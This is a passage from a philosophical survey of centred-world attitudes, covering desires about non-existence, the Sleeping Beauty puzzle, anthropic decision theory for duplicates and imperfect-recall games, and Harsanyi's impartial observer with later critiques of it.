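All attitudes still have objects of one kind, but a set that includes empty centres no longer corresponds to a property, because an empty centre has nobody in it to have the property. We therefore can't keep Lewis's account of wanting as wanting to have a property. An empty centre also doesn't specify who is missing. If a world contains neither Ann nor Bob, it has only one empty centre, with one utility. The woman who has lost her memory might care whether she is the missing Ann or the missing Bob, and this notation can't express the difference.

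### Judging a world from outside it

We can keep track of who is missing by separating the position from which Ann judges a world from the positions inside it. Let c be the centred world in which she is now deliberating, and let w be any world, whether or not it contains her. Her utility function becomes u(c, w). If c is centred on Ann now in world 3, and she cares only about Bob's welfare, world 4 has value 10 and world 3 has value 4. The time machine is then worth 7, as it should be.

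In general, we sum P(c, w | X) · u(c, w) over all combinations of a deliberating agent and a world. In Lewis's theory, by contrast, the individual at the centre both has the preference and lives through the outcome. Separating these roles complicates the theory and makes some of the probabilities strange. To assign any probability to the machine working, Ann has to give some credence to the possibility that, by deliberating in one world, she makes actual another world in which she never deliberated. If she merely regrets or welcomes her existence, she can compare the worlds without any such probability.

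Ninan's theory marks several individuals in each world, and he allows for people who are absent from a world. Otherwise, anyone who imagined anything would have to imagine that everyone they are acquainted with exists. Ninan suggests that a person's representative in a world might not exist there, or that the person might have no representative at all. Philosophers who think that everything exists necessarily can say that Ann is in world 4 but is not concrete there. This lets them keep the original formula, but it commits them to a controversial view about existence.

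Hanson's *It Is Good To Exist* applies a similar idea to the many "selves" a person has at different times and in different possible worlds, each of which could have its own utilities. If the selves agree closely enough about worlds in which some of them do not exist, he argues, it makes sense to ask how much the person wants those selves to exist. In the notation above, u(c, w) should then be roughly the same for Ann on Monday, Ann on Tuesday and the Ann who lives in paradise. If the selves disagree, we have to ask each one separately.

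### Turner's account of fit

*Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner 2009) changes the account of what it takes for an attitude to "fit" a world. A belief fits a world if it is true there, and a desire fits a world that satisfies it. A follower of Lewis would naturally say that an attitude fits a world if the person has the relevant property there. But if people can have properties only in worlds where they exist, Sadsack's desire fits no world. Beliefs face the same problem. If someone comes to believe, through clever arguments, that he does not exist, his belief is false in the actual world, but it should be true of worlds without him.

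Turner's solution uses Kit Fine's distinction between two kinds of truth. A proposition is true in a world if it exists there and describes that world correctly from inside. It is true at a world if it describes that world correctly from outside, whether or not the proposition itself exists there. Combining Sadsack with the property of non-existence gives the proposition that Sadsack does not exist. He has the property at a world if this proposition is true at that world. It is true at every world without him, so those worlds satisfy his desire.

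The same method works for Ann's wish that Bob thrive. The property is being such that Bob thrives, and combining it with any person gives the proposition that Bob thrives, which is true at world 4 and false at world 5. A critic may object that combining the property with Ann gives a proposition about Ann, which can't be true at a world where she doesn't exist. Turner is not sure that the two propositions are distinct, but he avoids the objection by taking the objects of attitudes to be functions that assign a proposition to each individual. For Ann's wish, he chooses the function that assigns everyone the proposition that Bob thrives.

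These functions work like Perry's rules for states of belief, but they need not match a set of centred worlds. Turner's function for Ann's wish assigns world 4 to her, but no ordinary centred world pairs her with world 4, because she does not exist there. A function can therefore contain information about absent people that a set of ordinary centred worlds cannot.

On this account, all attitudes have the same kind of object, as Lewis wanted, and a man who wrongly thinks he is Hume still believes the same thing as Hume. Turner accepts that replacing properties with functions may be a retreat, but thinks the new position is easier to defend. The account depends on Fine's distinction, which some philosophers think needs more explanation. It also covers only whether a world satisfies a desire, so to calculate expected utility we have to replace the proposition assigned to each individual with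 a utility for every world. Ann's function then gives 10 to world 4 and 4 to world 3, and the machine is again worth 7.

### Having died

Preferences about what happens after one's death need none of these repairs. A world in which Ann dies tomorrow contains Ann today, so it has a centre from which she can judge it. Suppose she cares only about Bob's welfare and is about to make a journey that she has a 0.3 chance of not surviving. Without insurance, his welfare will be 5 if she survives and 0 if she dies. With insurance, it will be 4 either way. The expected value is 4 with insurance and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 without it, so she should buy insurance. Ann exists in every world in this calculation, including those in which she dies before Bob receives the money.

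Nolan likewise distinguishes wanting not to exist any more from wanting never to have existed. Lewis can represent the former as wanting a life that ends before a certain time, which is a property one can have now. He can't represent it, as he did with graduate admissions, as wanting to be located after the end, because no stage of a person exists after their death to be relieved.

Hanson ranks living on above dying tomorrow, and dying tomorrow above never having existed. An ordinary centred utility function can compare the first two from where he is now, but comparing either with the third requires one of the repairs. The difference between death and never existing may also depend on the nature of time. Nolan describes a presentist who was glad that only the present exists, because after his death it would be true that he did not exist at all. Nolan adds that philosophers disagree about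 whether presentism would satisfy such a wish.

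## Duplicates who each say "everything to me"

Two nationalists from different countries may both believe "my country right or wrong". Armstrong (2017) uses this example in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* to show that identical agents can have different preferences. The two men could have exactly the same thoughts and still support opposite sides in a war. If each replaced "my country" with his country's name, they would still be enemies but no longer identical, because one would be thinking about France and the other about Spain.

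Suppose a machine copies a woman exactly, and the two women wake in identical rooms. These duplicates share all their evidence and word their preferences alike, so neither can tell which one she is. If both think "everything to me!", each wants every gain to go to her own room. Their preferences differ in the same way as Ann's and Bob's did when each had the goal "my welfare", but Ann and Bob knew who they were. Armstrong doubts we can assume that one duplicate would give up a chocolate so that the other could have three.

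### A coupon that pays on tails

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an incubator that tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two duplicates if it lands tails. Armstrong adds a bet in which everyone the incubator creates can pay x for a coupon that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Since they all reason alike from the same evidence, either everyone buys or nobody does. The evidential method takes this link between their choices into account, as it did for Lingens when he was sure the other amnesiac would choose as he did.

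Suppose a buyer cares about everyone's total winnings and gives tails a probability of 1/2. On tails, two people gain 1 − x each. On heads, one person loses x. Buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy if x is below 2/3. If she cares about average winnings instead, tails brings a gain of only 1 − x, however many people share in it. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should buy if x is below 1/2. At a price of 0.6, buying raises the expected total by 0.1 and lowers the expected average by 0.1.

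Both of these goals are de dicto. If she cares only about her own winnings, it doesn't matter to her whether someone else also buys a coupon. Let q be her credence in tails. Buying is worth q(1 − x) − (1 − q)x = q − x, so she should buy if x is below q.

### One half or two thirds

Philosophers have disagreed about q since Elga published the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she doesn't know which day it is. The incubator has two rooms in place of the two days.

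"Halfers" think Beauty's credence in tails should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she already knew on Sunday that she would wake. One principle behind this view is the self-sampling assumption, under which she starts from the ordinary probability of each world and then reasons as if she were randomly chosen from the observers in it. The waking on heads then gets 1/2, and each of the two wakings on tails gets 1/4. "Thirders" favour the self-indication assumption, under which she reasons as if she were randomly chosen from all the observers she might be. Each of the three possible wakings then gets 1/3, so her credence in tails is 2/3.

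Rees retells Elga's argument for thirds in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. If they told her it was Monday, she should therefore give heads and tails equal credence. If they told her the coin had landed tails, she should give Monday and Tuesday equal credence. Both comparisons hold only if the three wakings are equally likely. A halfer who learns that it is Monday has to raise her credence in heads to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, although the coin may not have been tossed yet. "Double halfers" keep it at 1/2, but they must depart from the usual rule for updating.

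Some philosophers also question the even split between Monday and Tuesday on tails. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, find that the view that people should give less credence to centres at which they would be massively deceived leads to puzzles much like Beauty's, including unequal credences about a fair coin. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, argues that a natural extension of standard Bayesian updating solves Beauty's problem without a principle of indifference between centres.

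Another difficulty with the self-sampling assumption is that its results depend on which observers Beauty counts herself among. Armstrong finds a parallel in the coupon bet when the buyer's average also includes n bystanders whom the bet doesn't affect. Buying then raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) on tails and lowers it by x/(1 + n) on heads. The most she should pay is 1/2 with no bystanders, 4/7 with one and about 0.66 with a hundred. Adding bystanders moves her price closer to that of a buyer who cares about the total, although she still cares about the average and her probability for tails is still 1/2.

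### Why the price does not reveal the credence

The most a woman will pay for the coupon depends on her credence in tails, q, but also on whom she cares about and whether she uses the evidential or the causal method, so an onlooker can't work out q from the price alone. On the causal method, she holds the other person's purchase fixed. If she cares about the total, buying her own coupon at price x adds 1 − x on tails and costs x on heads, so she pays up to q. If she cares about the average, her coupon adds only half as much on tails, so she pays up to q/(2 − q).

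| She cares about | Evidential, q = 1/2 | Causal, q = 2/3 | Evidential, q = 2/3 | Causal, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Average winnings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Her own winnings | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A woman who pays up to 2/3 may be a halfer who cares about everyone or a thirder who cares only about herself. Even if the onlooker knows that she cares about the total, she could be an evidential halfer or a causal thirder. Armstrong observes that these two types generally make the same decisions. The last row is an exception, because a buyer who cares only about her own winnings pays up to q on either method.

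The same ambiguity weakens an attempt to show that Beauty must be a thirder. Rees reports the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's argument that otherwise she will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that on Sunday she takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, and that at each waking she takes one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer would think each bet fair. On heads she ends up with −15 + 10 = −5, and on tails with 15 − 20 = −5. But an evidential halfer who cares about her total winnings would turn down the bet when she wakes, because accepting it means losing 20 on tails and winning only 10 on heads. Armstrong objects that such arguments make hidden assumptions about how much Beauty at one waking values what happens to her at the other.

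Rees thinks Beauty's betting odds differ from her credences because on tails she lives through both wakings and bets twice. He contrasts her with Dr Evil, a villain on the Moon. Dr Evil thinks there is an even chance that his enemies have a brain in a vat with exactly his experiences. His credence that he is the brain is 1/4, and he can bet at matching odds because he could never be both. This is right if Dr Evil cares only about himself. If he cared about the brain's losses as much as his own, he would have the same reason as Beauty to count a loss twice.

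In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the general approach of inventing decisions for Beauty and checking whether the choices each credence recommends seem reasonable on reflection. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that when someone is certain which world is actual, no bet could settle how she should divide her credence among its centres. In one of her examples, scientists make five copies of a sleeper and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. They feed each copy in proportion to her number, so the copies have very different weights when they wake. Before they can see or feel any difference, each bets on which number is hers. If they want to maximise their total winnings, all should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about each winner in proportion to her weight, all should bet on 10, provided that the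 heaviest weighs more than the two lightest together. They then act as if each were more likely to be a heavier copy.

Adlam concludes that credences of this sort only describe how much an agent cares about each centre. The desirability formula suggests why. P(w, i, t | X) and u(w, i, t) appear in it only as a product, so we can double one and halve the other without changing any choice. This is also true of credences in whole worlds, but Adlam thinks we can use experiment or theory to learn which of those credences will serve a given goal. A copy who already knows every fact about her world has no comparable method, since no physical process put her into one body instead of another.

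### Two ways to be selfish

Armstrong's own proposal, anthropic decision theory, uses only the ordinary probabilities of worlds, with no credences about location. An agent looks for what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a restriction on several agents' choices that comes true if they all believe it. For duplicates, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because duplicates who both believed it would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice. The agent accepts the self-confirming linking and maximises expected utility on that basis.

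If the duplicates have a common goal, Armstrong can derive their price from the plan a person would want her future copies committed to. This price is 2/3 if they value the total and 1/2 if they value the average. Selfish duplicates have no common goal, so he needs another principle. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) proposes that agents should make the same decision in any two problems with the same set-up, the same possible linked choices and the same utilities. At price x, a selfish buyer and a buyer who cares about the average both get −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, so Armstrong inferred that selfish duplicates should also pay up to 1/2.

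His 2017 paper divides selfish agents into two types. It calls the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and if the coin lands heads, each is equally likely to be the one who exists. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, while a psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about Snow White if Snow White is the only person who exists.

| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty | Total for everyone |
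|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x | 2 − 2x |
| Expected utility of buying | | ½ − ¾x | ½ − x | 1 − 1.5x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The sums are correct, but the prices depend heavily on the definitions. When Beauty is awake, she knows she is not in the world that contains only Snow White. If she rules it out, the other two probabilities rescale to 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, which are the thirder's credences. Her price doesn't change, because buying made no difference to her in that world. A physically selfish Beauty would therefore pay the same price as a thirder who cares only about her own winnings.

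The psychological definition is harder to justify. Under it, Beauty cares about Snow White on heads because their minds are identical, but ignores her on tails, where their minds are just as identical. If she cared about Snow White on tails too, she would pay up to 2/3. Armstrong presents the two types only as definitions, to avoid settling what personal identity is. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who could change their own definition of it would be motivated to do so.

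Critics had already attacked the 2011 argument. One commenter pointed out that three copies in three equally likely worlds, one with heads and two with tails, would face the same choices and utilities, and that caring about the average would then justify paying up to 2/3. Armstrong also required both problems to have the same worlds, with the same number of people in each. The post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* also disputes the supposed match with people who care about the average.

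Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, raised a different problem. (Under that theory, an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it made any observations.) Suppose a selfish duplicate learns that she is in room 1, which the incubator fills whether the coin lands heads or tails, and can buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Armstrong replied that before learning this, she would plan to buy it for anything below 2/3. At a price of x, the plan earns her 1 − x on heads and costs her x/2 on average on tails, since she might be in room 2 and not have to pay. Once she knows she is in room 1, tails costs her the full x, so she will pay only up to 1/2. At a price of 0.6 she plans to buy and then refuses, which leaves her open to exploitation.

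Armstrong says the reversal happens because the news changes a selfish agent's utilities as well as her information. But a selfish halfer who updates her credences in the usual way would pay up to 2/3 at both times, because her credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns her room. The reversal therefore comes from combining selfishness with refusing to update.

In another of Wei Dai's examples, experimenters toss a coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell one person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should surely be willing to pay up to 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. But if she averages only over the people she might be, and weights the two worlds equally, she will pay only 0.50. At a price of x, the 99 people who hear "heads" in the heads world each gain 1 − x, and the one person who hears it in the tails world loses x. Armstrong first averaged over all 100 people, which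 gives 0.99 but requires a selfish woman to count people she knows she is not. He then suggested that an average over those who heard "heads" has to allow for the greater chance of hearing it in the heads world. Her 0.99 credence in heads after the announcement already does this.

### The independence axiom

Wei Dai has also argued that uncertainty about one's location makes the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility, harder to justify. Under the axiom, an agent who prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. This is reasonable if only one of the prizes will ever exist, because C then can't affect the value of A. But if p is the probability of being one of two duplicates, both prizes exist, and what happens to one duplicate may matter to the other.

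In his example, a woman and her duplicate wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives her vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the duplicate. The goal is for at least one of the women to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to work. Since both women press the same button, A and B each succeed with probability 1/2, and C is certain to succeed.

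Each woman has credence 1/2 that she is the original, so button C looks to her like an even lottery between getting vaccine A and getting vaccine B. Independence implies that a lottery between two equally good prizes is as good as either prize, yet C is clearly the best button. Wei Dai considers describing the results for both women together, such as "both of us get vaccine A". This removes the conflict, but then the probability of being the original has no role in the decision. He concludes that such probabilities will need a meaning based on their use in a wider decision theory.

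The example does not count against utilities that vary with the centre. The goal is de dicto, so the success of button C has utility 1 at both women's centres. The evidential formula then gives C a value of 1 and the other buttons 1/2. If each woman cares only about getting a working vaccine herself, all three buttons have value 1/2 for her, as independence requires. The difficulty arises from treating one woman's vaccination as a complete outcome when the goal concerns both women.

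### Plans made beforehand and choices made from within

Duplicates with a common goal resemble one forgetful person, a case game theorists have studied for decades. Battigalli (1997) reports Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's finding that such a person may want to abandon the best plan even though his preferences over outcomes haven't changed. Their standard example is an absent-minded driver who, at each of two identical exits, can't remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

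If he has to do the same thing at every exit, the best plan is to drive on, which is worth 1. But on reaching an exit he may think there is an even chance it is the second, which makes turning off seem worth 2. If he follows this reasoning, he will turn off at the first exit and get 0. He can do better by driving on with some probability p at each exit. This plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3.

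With the right credences, the driver has no reason to depart from this plan. A thirder weights the exits by how often he expects to reach them, so his credence is 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. Suppose he uses the causal method and assumes he will follow the plan at any later exit. Turning off is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are worth the same to him, he can let chance decide, as planned.

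The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied how far choices made from within a situation can match the best plan made beforehand. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) compare the best plan with two ways of choosing from within: the causal method combined with a general form of thirding, and the evidential method combined with a general form of double halving. The best plan always satisfies both, because no change to part of it could improve it. The first two columns of the coupon table illustrate this for the total and the average, since both methods give the price that someone would set before the toss.

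The other combinations can conflict with the plan. An evidential thirder who cares about the total buys the coupon at a price of 0.7, although this lowers the expected total, calculated before the toss, by 0.05. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends this combination. The post argues that beliefs can be reasonable even when acting on them doesn't give good results, and points out that an agent may be able to commit to a policy in advance.

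A choice can also pass the tests and still be part of a poor plan. Suppose two duplicates who care about their total winnings get 2 if both press a right-hand button, 1 if both press the left, and nothing if they differ. On the causal method, each should press left if she expects the other to, so they can end up with only 1. The evidential method avoids this, because pressing right is evidence that the other woman does the same. But suppose one woman's room is red and the other's is green, and each evaluates her choice while holding the plan for the other colour fixed. Pressing left in both rooms then passes the evidential test too. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) makes the general point that acts that are each best in their own situation need not form the best plan, even for a player who never faces the same situation twice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and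 colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to games with several players.

### Gains to one duplicate only

A reply to Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a case that, unlike those so far, makes a selfish duplicate choose between her own gain and the other's. A machine is about to duplicate Ann, and afterwards only one of the two women will have a choice. She can take 1 unit of pleasure for herself or give 2 units to the other. If she cares only about herself, she will take the 1 unit. The reply assumes that before the duplication, Ann would prefer the chooser to give away the 2.

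Whether Ann prefers this depends on how she values the two women. Her goal is "my welfare", but after the duplication both women remember being Ann. Suppose she gives the chooser's welfare a weight of k and the other woman's a weight of 1 − k. Taking is worth k to her and giving is worth 2(1 − k), so she prefers giving if k is below 2/3. She therefore prefers giving if she weights the women equally, or if she thinks only the original will be her and the original and the duplicate are equally likely to be the chooser. If she cares only about the original and knows the original will choose, k is 1 and she wants the chooser to take. If she thinks neither woman will be her, she doesn't care. As Armstrong notes, even a selfish agent has to value a sufficiently close future version of herself, but people can disagree about what counts as close enough.

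If Ann gives equal weights and can change her own goal, she has a reason to rewrite it before the machine starts. She could replace "my welfare" with "the welfare of the two women who come out of this machine". Each woman would then give away the 2 if she had the choice. Without the rewrite, neither the evidential nor the causal method gives the chooser a selfish reason to follow Ann's plan once she knows that she is the chooser.

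Small changes to the case can make the rewrite unnecessary. If both women had the same choice, a selfish woman using the evidential method would give, since she would expect to receive 2 instead of keeping 1, though a selfish woman using the causal method would still take. If the women could bind themselves before learning which of them would choose, each would have an even chance of being the one who chooses, so a policy of giving would be worth 1 to her and a policy of taking would be worth 1/2.

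The conflict between Ann and the chooser does not show that either is irrational. A single centred utility function can count both women's welfare equally before the duplication and only that of the woman at the centre afterwards, just as one function produced Ann's two preferences about rewards on days 11 and 12. A philosopher who judges rationality at each moment separately can say that Ann is right to rewrite her goal and that, if she doesn't, the chooser is right to take the 1.

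Wei Dai's post describes three ways to design a selfish agent, which differ in whether the agent would want to change itself. The first agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable model of an artificial agent. The second has a fixed utility function over worlds, and this function contains a detailed description of the agent. The third starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

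Wei Dai argues that the first and third designs would not endorse themselves on reflection. He tests them with a predictor who tosses a coin, asks for a small payment if it lands tails, and pays a large reward if it lands heads to anyone who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, both agents would want to be agents that pay, but after seeing tails they would refuse. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies more generally when agents maintain their properties over time, and gives some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

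The second design avoids this problem, but Wei Dai points out that people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One reply suggests using a pointer instead. A number that marks a position in a computer's files refers to whatever is stored there, which differs from one machine to another. A de se goal works the same way. Duplicating Ann copies the pointer into a second body, where it picks out a different woman. A duplicate can't replace the pointer with a fixed description that fits only her until she learns something that distinguishes her from the other woman.

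A selfish person who notices all this could freeze her current values by turning them into a fixed description, as the third kind of agent would want to. Wei Dai thinks a human might instead regard the earlier narrowing of her concern as a mistake and undo it. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. He doesn't choose between these options, and adds that she might also keep her present way of deciding, inconsistencies included, because she values not becoming too alien.

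## Choosing a society without knowing who one will be

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) that to judge societies morally is to rank them as if one had an equal chance of being each member. Someone who does this is an impartial observer, who imagines choosing without knowing who she will be, much as a duplicate must choose without knowing which woman she is. According to *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018), Harsanyi sketched this argument in a few lines because he wanted to derive a measure of social welfare from the then-new theory of expected utility.

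### Averaging over centres

Let u(w, i) be the utility the observer gives to being individual i in world w. We can leave out the time because she is judging whole lives. If the world has n members, its value to her is

V(w) = (1/n) Σ u(w, i),

where the sum runs over the members. This is the expected utility of living in w with a probability of 1/n of being each of them. The table applies the formula to the three worlds of Ann and Bob, first with utility equal to welfare and then with utility equal to its square root.

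| | Welfare of Ann, Bob | Average welfare | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 10, 0 | 5 | 1.58 |
| World 2 | 0, 10 | 5 | 1.58 |
| World 3 | 4, 4 | 4 | 2 |

An observer who averages welfare prefers either unequal world to the equal one, while an observer who averages the square roots of welfare prefers the equal world. The second observer would still choose the equal world if everyone's welfare there fell to 3, because the square root of 3, about 1.73, is higher than the average square root in either unequal world. The first observer would choose the equal world only if everyone's welfare there were above 5.

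If Ann and Bob each hold their own centre fixed, they rank worlds in opposite orders by the goal "my welfare". If both average over the two centres, they rank whole worlds the same way by that goal. Ann made the same calculation after her accident, when her credence that she was Ann was 0.5. But she was actually uncertain, whereas the observer may know who she is and assumes equal chances for the sake of fairness.

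The square root could mean that the observer dislikes risk, or that the original figures exaggerate how much better paradise is than a tolerable life. Harsanyi assumed that the utilities describing an observer's choices between lotteries also measure differences in well-being. If so, the observer who picks world 3 is still picking the world with the highest average well-being, measured by the square roots rather than the original figures. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers this assumption much more contestable than Harsanyi realised, since an observer might be cautious about risks to well-being itself.

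### A common unit for Ann and Bob

Suppose we double Bob's welfare figures, so that he has 0 in world 1, 20 in world 2 and 8 in world 3. As long as he is certain that he is Bob, he will make the same choices as before, even between gambles. But the average welfare levels in the three worlds are now 5, 10 and 6, so an observer who was indifferent between worlds 1 and 2 now prefers world 2. The average therefore depends on how a gain to Bob compares with a gain to Ann, a comparison that someone who is certain who she is never has to make.

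If we instead add 100 to the utility of being Bob in every world, each average rises by 50 and the ranking stays the same. With a fixed population, the observer needs to compare only the sizes of gains and losses. Someone who wanted to help whoever is worst off would need to compare levels of well-being to know who that is. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue that a theory of well-being must allow for both kinds of comparison. In a companion paper, they observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference was larger than the improvement an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child's life.

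Many economists hold that a person is better off in one situation than in another if she prefers it. This makes it difficult to compare Ann's well-being with Bob's, because each of them has a separate ranking of worlds, and neither ranking shows how their lives compare. Harsanyi's solution was to consider the observer's extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another.

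The observer's preferences between lotteries then supply the common unit. Set the utility of being Ann in world 2 at 0 and of being Ann in world 1 at 10. Suppose the observer is indifferent between being Bob in world 3 for certain and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of being Ann in world 1 and a 0.6 chance of being Ann in world 2. Being Bob in world 3 then has a utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

As Greaves and Lederman point out, extended preferences are preferences over centred worlds. In their example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also prefer being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. In that case she ranks a world centred on Makena above a world centred on Laurence. Her ordinary preference for meat is part of the same ranking, but it is only between worlds centred on Makena.

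### Living as Ann or living where Ann lives

Harsanyi's observer has to imagine having Ann's tastes, education and values as well as her house and job. Imagining Ann's life with Ann's tastes, rather than the observer's own, can change the result. Suppose paradise is silent, and that Ann loves silence while Bob can hardly bear it. Bob's welfare in paradise is now only 1, and the other figures are unchanged. Average welfare is 5 in world 1, 0.5 in world 2 and 4 in world 3, so an observer who averages welfare should choose world 1.

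If Bob judges Ann's life in world 1 by his own tastes, he gives it 1 instead of 10. His average for world 1 falls to 0.5, and he chooses world 3. He may believe he is being impartial, but he has ignored how much Ann enjoys the silence.

Centred worlds distinguish being Bob in Ann's circumstances from being Ann with Ann's tastes. Ann and Bob swap places between worlds 1 and 2, so the first is (world 2, Bob) and the second is (world 1, Ann). Bob can evaluate the first as he would any other change in his life, because the centre is still Bob. He needs an extended preference only to evaluate the second.

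### Sue Dean and Cleopatra

Adler doubts that an observer can always imagine herself as someone else. He describes Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. If she could not have been born at a very different time, there is no possible world in which she was Mark Antony's lover or wrote *Hamlet*, and Harsanyi would be asking her to choose between two impossibilities.

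The example of wishing to be a poached egg suggests an answer. On Lewis's view, the object of the wish is a property, so he can have the wish even though he could not be an egg. Sue Dean can likewise prefer being Cleopatra on the throne to being Shakespeare at his desk, even though she could be neither.

Greaves and Lederman argue in the same way from the case of Heimson, who believes that he is Hume. Whatever explains how he can believe this without believing that Heimson is Hume should also explain how he could prefer to be Hume. They add that the observer doesn't have to forget who she is, because people can prefer things they know are not so. Makena can prefer to be cured while knowing that she will stay ill. It also doesn't matter that she could never act on a preference for being Laurence, since a sick person who can do nothing about an illness still prefers to be well.

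Adler rejects a defence of this kind. He argues that if Sue Dean knows who she is, she can think "I am Cleopatra" only as make-believe, and people's preferences about fiction are a poor guide to well-being. She might prefer living as a contented accountant to living as a drug addict who is killed just as she resolves to reform, yet prefer the addict's life as a story. If she forgets who she is, she can take both lives seriously, but she loses information that a well-informed preference requires, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her.

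Makena's case answers part of this objection, because she knows she won't recover but doesn't therefore treat her recovery as fiction. But Makena could have been healthy, whereas Sue Dean could not have been Cleopatra, so the comparison also depends on Lewis's view that a person can want a property she could not have. That view gives Sue Dean something to prefer, but it doesn't ensure that she can imagine Cleopatra's life well enough for her preference to be informed.

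Adler objects to comparing only the parts of each life that she could have had, because the parts she leaves out may matter to how well the life goes. Comparing only what the lives feel like from the inside also fails. Adler imagines a "Fakespeare" who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including his beliefs about how good the plays are, but whose plays are junk. He thinks Shakespeare's life is much better.

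### Sympathy in place of empathy

Adler's other objection to Harsanyi is that the observer's preferences may have nothing to do with well-being. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. An observer who cares about all five equally may not mind which of them she is, because the society is the same in every case. Her indifference does not mean that the poorest person is as well off as the richest.

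This observer has a de dicto goal, so she assigns the same utility to every centre in a world, and averaging over the centres returns that utility. Harsanyi's method therefore derives an impartial ranking only from a self-regarding utility function, since averaging doesn't change a ranking that is already impartial.

Adler proposes replacing empathy (imagining oneself in another person's position) with sympathy (caring about that person). To compare two possible lives for Ann, an observer such as Sue Dean asks which world she would prefer if she cared only about Ann. Sue does not have to imagine being Ann, so it doesn't matter whether she could have been Ann. Because she considers only Ann, she also avoids the impartial attitude that caused the trouble with the five incomes. When Sue compares two of her own possible lives, sympathy for herself is ordinary self-interest.

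This method can't compare Ann's life in world 1 with Bob's in world 3, because nobody can care only about Ann and only about Bob at the same time. For comparisons between people, Adler instead asks the observer to judge which person is better off. He accepts that this explains well-being partly in terms of judgements about well-being, but denies that the circle is vicious. He compares his account with the view that an object is red if its surface makes it look red to normal observers.

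Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief. Harsanyi's followers wanted to base comparisons between people on preferences, and they would have to give that up if they accepted Adler's account. But an observer who only wants to rank Ann and Bob's worlds doesn't need to base her comparisons on preferences. She can put her judgements into the formula as long as she judges how much better off one person is than another.

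An observer who cares about Ann may still disagree with her about what is good for her, for example by giving more weight to her health and less to her enjoyment than she does. Adler's account allows this, but he also offers a stricter version for readers who think Ann's own informed, self-interested preferences should settle how her possible lives compare.

### Do all observers agree?

Harsanyi believed that observers would share one extended ranking if they described the alternatives fully enough. Suppose one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi argued that their upbringing and other causes must explain the difference, and that the two would rank the lives the same way if the description of each life included those causes.

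Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what shapes a preference with what the preference is about. In his illustration, someone's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t, as described by the function

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

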